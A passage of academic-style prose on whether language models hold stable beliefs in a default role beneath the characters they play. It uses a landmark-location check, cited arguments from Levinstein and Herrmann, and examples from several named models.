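The six tests would still be meaningful if this were right. They measure whether content from one role affects the answers given in another, which requires a default role with accurate, stable answers but not a self behind the roles. The guessing game suggests checking the default role's answers by asking many times, in many different prompts, where the tower really is. If the answer is always "Paris", the model has a commitment about the tower that it lacks about the object in the game.

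Some evidence supports such a default. Gemini returned to its usual identity when told to stop playing implausible roles, and Gemma still answered nearly all generic factual questions correctly after the chakras conversation. Most characters also agree about the location of nearly every landmark, so a network would need much less capacity to store these facts once and adjust them for a particular character than to learn them separately for each one.

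Learning by predicting text doesn't rule this out. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people still form many accurate beliefs. Shanahan's web page summarising this work, *Large Language Models*, describes ways of overcoming the obstacles that could gradually justify talking more literally about a model's beliefs.

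But a stable default does not fully answer the objection. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that no prompt can reveal what a model "really thinks" independently of context, because the model can use everything in the prompt, including the request to be sincere. Asking the same question in many prompts shows how widely an answer holds, but each reply still depends on its prompt.

The default is also harder to identify when researchers can't check an answer against the world, as they can for the tower's location. When GPT-5 answers a moral dilemma differently after a debate, the change alone doesn't show which answer was sincere.
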